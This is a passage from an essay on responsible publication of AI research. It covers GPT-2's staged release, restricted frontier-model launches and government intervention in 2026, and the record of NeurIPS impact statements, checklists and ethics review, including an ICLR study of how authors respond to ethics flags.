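The same questions apply to defenders, along with some others. Will publication get more people to work on a defence? Does an effective defence exist? If so, how hard is it to put in place everywhere?

A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the maker can send the fix to every user over the internet. But when criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, they exploited a weakness that, as with fake video, nobody could patch. Detecting fake voices might mean monitoring ordinary calls and flagging some real callers by mistake. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open science, which may still outweigh the harm.

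They also rejected a common argument for publishing, that somebody else soon will. A researcher should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise everyone can use everyone else as an excuse. The objection that others could replicate GPT-2 therefore counts if spammers could have built it themselves, since publication would have given them less, but not if another university was about to release a copy.

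The rule is persuasive as a way to choose norms, but less persuasive as a guide for a single lab whose rivals have already decided. If only one lab holds back, it gives up the benefits of openness and prevents little harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem.

The framework mildly favours caution with GPT-2. Releasing the trained model mostly helped people who lacked the $50,000 or the skill to train one, and many spammers fit that description better than a government propaganda office does. Among the defenders, large platforms like Facebook employed AI researchers and could have built their own model. University researchers had the most to gain from a release, but OpenAI's partnerships and published samples met some of their needs. These considerations favour a delay only if GPT-2 was good enough to be worth misusing, and the evidence from 2019 does not settle that.

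### Openness and who controls a release

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggest that people who disagree about publication often share values but hold different beliefs. They may disagree about how large the risks are, whether restrictions work, or whether much more dangerous systems will arrive soon. Huyen, for example, doubted that restricting GPT-2 had worked, while Clark was preparing for later systems, so both could be right.

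Restrictions also risk concentrating control over AI in a few wealthy labs and countries. Whittlestone and Ovadya think established procedures and institutions could reduce this risk by stopping labs from citing possible misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. OpenAI built GPT-2, assessed the danger, chose the partners and decided when to release the model. Its partners' findings informed the decisions, but no outside body could have overruled OpenAI.

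A journal would be more independent than a developer, but it has much less control over a model's release. A developer holds the only copies of a new model, so it can publish a small version, share the full one under a contract, or run the model on its own servers and cut off users who abuse it. An editor receives a finished manuscript and has little power over it if it is already online as a preprint. No journal had any control over GPT-2's release, because OpenAI published the technical paper itself.

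Staged release also suits models better than papers, because an editor can't publish a weaker version of an idea the way OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with half the parameters in August. The nearest equivalent is redaction. An editor has the most influence when authors have not yet released their model or code, because the journal can then make publication depend on a release plan and offer its prestige in return. A requirement for an ethics statement, like the one in the 2021 editorial, could at most prompt authors to think about such a plan.

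### Limited releases in 2026

By 2026 the leading American labs were limiting access to some of their strongest models, though seldom as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. In April, InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given its most capable model only to a consortium of technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

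Less than three months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Vetted organisations got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. This reverses the order of a staged release, since trusted users had the powerful model first and the public got a restricted one later.

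Days later, on 12 June, the US government used export controls against the new models, in what Brennan Center (2026) called a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, and according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare they returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary, because it apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone had bypassed the safeguards, rather than a formal test against agreed limits. The episode also shows that the access ratchet largely does not apply to hosted models. Anthropic could take Fable 5 away from its users, which OpenAI could never have done with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

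Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to begin with a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened all three versions to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It released them publicly on 9 July, after what Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026) describes as the first clearance of an American frontier model through a government access process. The weaker versions did not come out ahead of the strongest one, so this was vetted access followed by general release.

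OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including people who defend computer systems. Some of OpenAI's critics had made much the same objection to the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019.

Developers still formally decide whether to release their models. The executive order of 2 June sets up a voluntary scheme in which security agencies build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the scheme, as Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Yet within a month of signing the order, the government had forced one company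 to withdraw its models and persuaded another to delay a launch. In practice, American labs now need at least the government's tacit consent to release their strongest models.

In 2019, OpenAI called for governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically. Clark still supported that in 2024, but in a passage quoted by Willison (2024) he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, since governments rarely give power back. The 2026 system is also less open about its reasons than OpenAI was with GPT-2. OpenAI published its partners' findings and the factors it weighed, though it set no thresholds. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot check what a model must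 do to pass.

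## Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS and after

The largest experiment in responsible publication of AI papers took place at NeurIPS, whose organisers required every submission in 2020 to discuss its effects on society. They dropped the requirement in March 2021, about six weeks before the Partnership on AI's white paper came out, so *Nature Machine Intelligence* announced its ethics statement just after the conference had stopped requiring one. The journal's editor-in-chief, Liesbeth Venema, had been on a panel at a workshop about the experiment in December 2020, according to the Partnership on AI's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (2020).

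### From an essay to a conference rule

The idea goes back to *It's Time to Do Something*, an essay that Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) first posted in March 2018. They complained that computing researchers advertise the benefits of their work and ignore the harms, like medical researchers who never mention side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". As a first test of what is reasonable, they suggested including any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply, but it misses harms that journalists haven't noticed yet, which are the ones authors could most usefully point out.

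Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They answered that researchers already make such predictions when they promise benefits to funders. They also expected some authors to copy standard phrases, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing. They thought conferences should still publish a paper that everyone agrees will do more harm than good, but that employers should count such projects against researchers who keep choosing them.

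NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) adopted the core of the proposal by requiring every submission to include a *broader impact statement*, a section on the work's possible good and bad effects on society. The section did not count towards the eight-page limit. In a separate FAQ, NeurIPS (2020) allowed researchers whose work was very theoretical to write that the discussion was not applicable. Everyone else could follow a template with one sentence each on benefits, harms and the consequences if the system fails.

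In the FAQ, the organisers promised that nobody would reject a paper solely because of its impact section. In the call for papers, they reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, for example if its data reinforced unfair bias or its main purpose was to cause injury. These positions are compatible if the promise concerned the text of the statement and the warning concerned the research, in which case harmful research could be rejected even if its statement was thoughtful. In practice the organisers did not keep the two fully separate, because they accepted some papers only on condition that the authors rewrote the statement.

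### The thirteen papers

A technical reviewer can mark a paper with an *ethics flag*, which sends it to *ethics review*, an assessment of its ethical problems or risks that is separate from the judgement of its technical merit. Michael Littman, one of the organisers, explained the plan in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020). Technical reviewers would judge only the technical contribution, and a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from a second group with expertise in ethics. The Partnership later recommended a similar split between peer review and risk review.

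The second group had 22 members and saw only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. It received 13 of the more than 9,000 submissions. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. The conference presumably accepted the other two without conditions.

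The programme chairs were pleased with the process. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a computer scientist's post on the blog Computational Complexity, quotes their account but objects that outsiders could not tell which criteria led to the four rejections. Authors might have used biased data or broken professional rules, or reviewers might have disliked the research question. Without published reasons, other authors could learn little from the decisions.

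Prunkl and colleagues published their analysis in *Nature Machine Intelligence* a few months before the editorial. They compared the NeurIPS rule with the institutional review boards that protect research participants and with the impact sections in grant applications. Boards and funders usually review research before it starts, whereas NeurIPS authors wrote their statements after finishing the work, when they could do little to change its design.

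The comparison also showed a problem with asking scientists to predict consequences without help. A British funder once required nanoscience researchers to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their proposals. Most listed minor risks, such as those to laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, some said they had felt out of their depth.

### What authors wrote in 2020

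*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examines the impact statements of all 1,898 accepted papers. The mean length was 169 words, about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The shortest statements read "Not applicable", while the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. The statements were short partly because the example the organisers recommended had only 191 words.

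About 10 percent of papers opted out of the impact statement. The rate was 25 percent in theory and 24 percent in optimisation, but only 2 percent in applications and 1 percent in the social aspects of machine learning. Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement over 60 words was a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. They found 74 of these ambiguous and counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 7 to 11 percent, depending on how strictly the ambiguous statements are judged.

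To see whether authors emphasised benefits over harms, the researchers counted words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude, as the researchers acknowledge, because an author can write that a method could help doctors find tumours without using any synonym of "positive".

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements and coded them by theme. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary, 24 percent dealt with bias, 21 percent with robustness and reliability, 19 percent with privacy, 10 percent with the environment and 6 percent with labour. Some authors left out harms, denied that there were any, or mentioned them only briefly. This is stronger evidence for the word count's result than the word count alone.

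In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers online about how they had approached the broader impact statement. About 37 of them had submitted to NeurIPS. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84 percent had written it without help from outside the team. More than three-quarters of those who submitted believed that the statement had not affected the decision on their paper. One respondent said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued being made to think about consequences, and 92 percent said that examples would have helped them most. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through email lists, Slack and social media, so people with strong views may be overrepresented, and the percentages for submitters are based on only a few dozen answers.

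None of these studies could establish whether the requirement changed anyone's research. A team that dropped a dataset after a long argument about privacy might have submitted the same paragraph as a team that first thought about privacy an hour before the deadline. Abandoned projects would not appear in the data. There were no compulsory statements from 2019 for comparison, and Ashurst and colleagues had data only on accepted papers. Still, the requirement is unlikely to have had a large effect on the papers submitted that year, because most authors spent little time on the statement and had nearly finished the work when they wrote it.

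### The checklist and the unreliable flags

On 26 March 2021 the new programme chairs announced a different approach, which *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes. They had concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. Instead of having to write a separate section, authors answered a list of questions, most of them on topics such as limitations, proofs and reproducibility. Two questions in NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) were whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society and whether their paper conformed to the ethics guidelines. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) explains that the conference drew up those guidelines to help authors and reviewers.

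Any discussion of harms now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could use it for another experiment instead.

NeurIPS also expanded its ethics review, and *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned them to every flagged paper, including those likely to fail on technical grounds, because it wanted to educate authors more than to police them. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9 percent. The chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted eight, all of which were eventually accepted.

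The flags were very inconsistent. That year NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees to measure how much peer review depends on chance. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13 percent of the time. Acceptance decisions were also noisy, but less so. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) estimate that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again.

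Experts did not agree much more often. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35 percent, and they disagreed on another 26 percent. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Others had failed to flag papers that used withdrawn datasets or generated faces and voices, which the chairs found only through a late keyword search of the submissions.

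### A statement from everyone, a checklist or a rule by topic

The 2020 rule had the widest coverage, applying to text generators and programs that design molecules as well as to face classifiers. The checklist covered the same papers, but an author could answer its question about harms in one sentence. The journal's narrower rule would not cover the text generator or the molecule-design program, but an editor can apply it fairly consistently. A keyword search found the face and voice papers that reviewers overlooked in 2021, but no such search would find every paper that might help a propagandist.

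Requiring an impact statement with every submission takes a lot of authors' time. If each statement took an hour, authors of 9,000 submissions spent about four and a half working years on them in 2020, and ethics reviewers then saw thirteen papers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the organisers also wanted authors to reflect, but nobody measured how much of the time they spent reflecting. A checklist takes less of the authors' time and shifts some of the work to ethics reviewers. In 2021 the reviewers found authors' pointers to the relevant passages insufficient and often had to read the whole paper. A separate section would have made their job easier. Under the journal's rule, most authors don't have to write a statement, and the editor still gets one to read from the rest.

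All three designs leave authors with a motive to play down risk. Prunkl and colleagues note that this motive may be stronger for company employees, because their employers may fear lost business or lawsuits. The journal's rule handles one part of the problem better, because the paper's subject triggers the requirement and authors cannot escape it by keeping quiet about harms. Like the NeurIPS designs, however, it does nothing to make the statement honest.

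*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that adapted its guidelines from those of NeurIPS, compromises by expecting a discussion of negative effects "when applicable". Its list of possible harms includes weapons, surveillance and deception, so the text generator would need a statement. But authors and reviewers must decide for themselves when a discussion is applicable, and the flags of 2021 suggest that they would often disagree. The guidelines are more useful where they suggest changes to the work. They advise authors to replace a harmful application that is incidental to a new method, for example by classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity.

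### Three proposals from the field

In a 2022 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Srikumar and colleagues responded to these early results with three proposals. Two of the co-authors, Abuhamad and Ashurst, had studied the 2020 statements.

They first asked for more research on how ethics review affects behaviour. Organisers should say what a requirement is for, survey authors and reviewers, and share the results, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it has worked. They also wanted more experiments, especially in fields close to policing, employment and health care, and suggested that conferences could begin with voluntary statements to give authors less reason to game the process. Voluntary statements would probably be better, but would come mostly from authors who already care about consequences.

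Finally, they proposed regular meetings where editors and conference organisers could compare experiences with funders, social scientists and public interest advocates. They cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, as an example of scientists setting norms for their own field. They also described a scheme at Stanford University that avoids the problem of timing by requiring AI researchers to identify risks to society, and explain how the design of the research will reduce them, when they apply for certain funding.

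### Flags and resubmissions in 2026

NeurIPS has kept the checklist, and as of April 2026 its *Paper Checklist* guidelines still referred authors to the 2021 announcement. Its 2026 handbook links the checklist to a code of ethics on harms from the research process and wider effects on society and the environment. Conferences on language processing use a similar list, which NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* traces largely to the NeurIPS one. ICML uses impact statements, and its 2025 guidance told authors to address any copyrighted material in their datasets in those statements. At ICLR, another large machine learning conference, reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper under one of six ethics categories.

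ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers, so outsiders can follow a paper after it is rejected. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (September 2026), Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues used these records to test whether authors change their research after it is flagged, which earlier studies could not do. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 flagged papers. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew. The team searched for later versions of the 1,857 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, checked the likely matches by hand, and kept 446.

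For each pair, they compared the passages that the flag concerned. They counted a change to the research only if the authors altered their methods, such as data or experiments, or their procedures, such as consent or the terms of release.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

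In 83 percent of cases, the authors ignored the concern or responded only by rewriting text. In the other 17 percent, they took steps such as removing identifying details, adding safety evaluations or restricting access to data.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Usually only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern. The team invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three accepted. One of them, who had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results almost unchanged, compared peer review to a "coin flip".

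The 17 percent probably underestimates how often authors respond to a justified concern, because some flags are mistaken and authors can reasonably ignore those. For 35 percent of flags at NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers saw no issue. If the same share of ICLR flags were baseless, and none of the changes followed a baseless flag, the rate among the rest would be about 26 percent. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that the study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. On the other hand, some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons, which would make the 17 percent too high. These corrections are unlikely to raise the rate above half.

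The study covers only rejected papers, whose authors no longer had to satisfy the original reviewers. In 2021, by contrast, all eight papers that NeurIPS accepted with ethical conditions were published. Authors apparently cooperate when acceptance depends on it. A journal that can withhold its decision until they make the changes is therefore better placed to secure them, although a rejected author can still publish elsewhere.

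To close that gap, Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then reassess the concern. NeurIPS set a precedent in 2020, when it made authors declare recent rejections and summarise what they had changed. Because so many flags are mistaken, new reviewers under the proposal would not see the earlier review or scores. Nishi and colleagues also suggest an ethics check before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data and design experiments.
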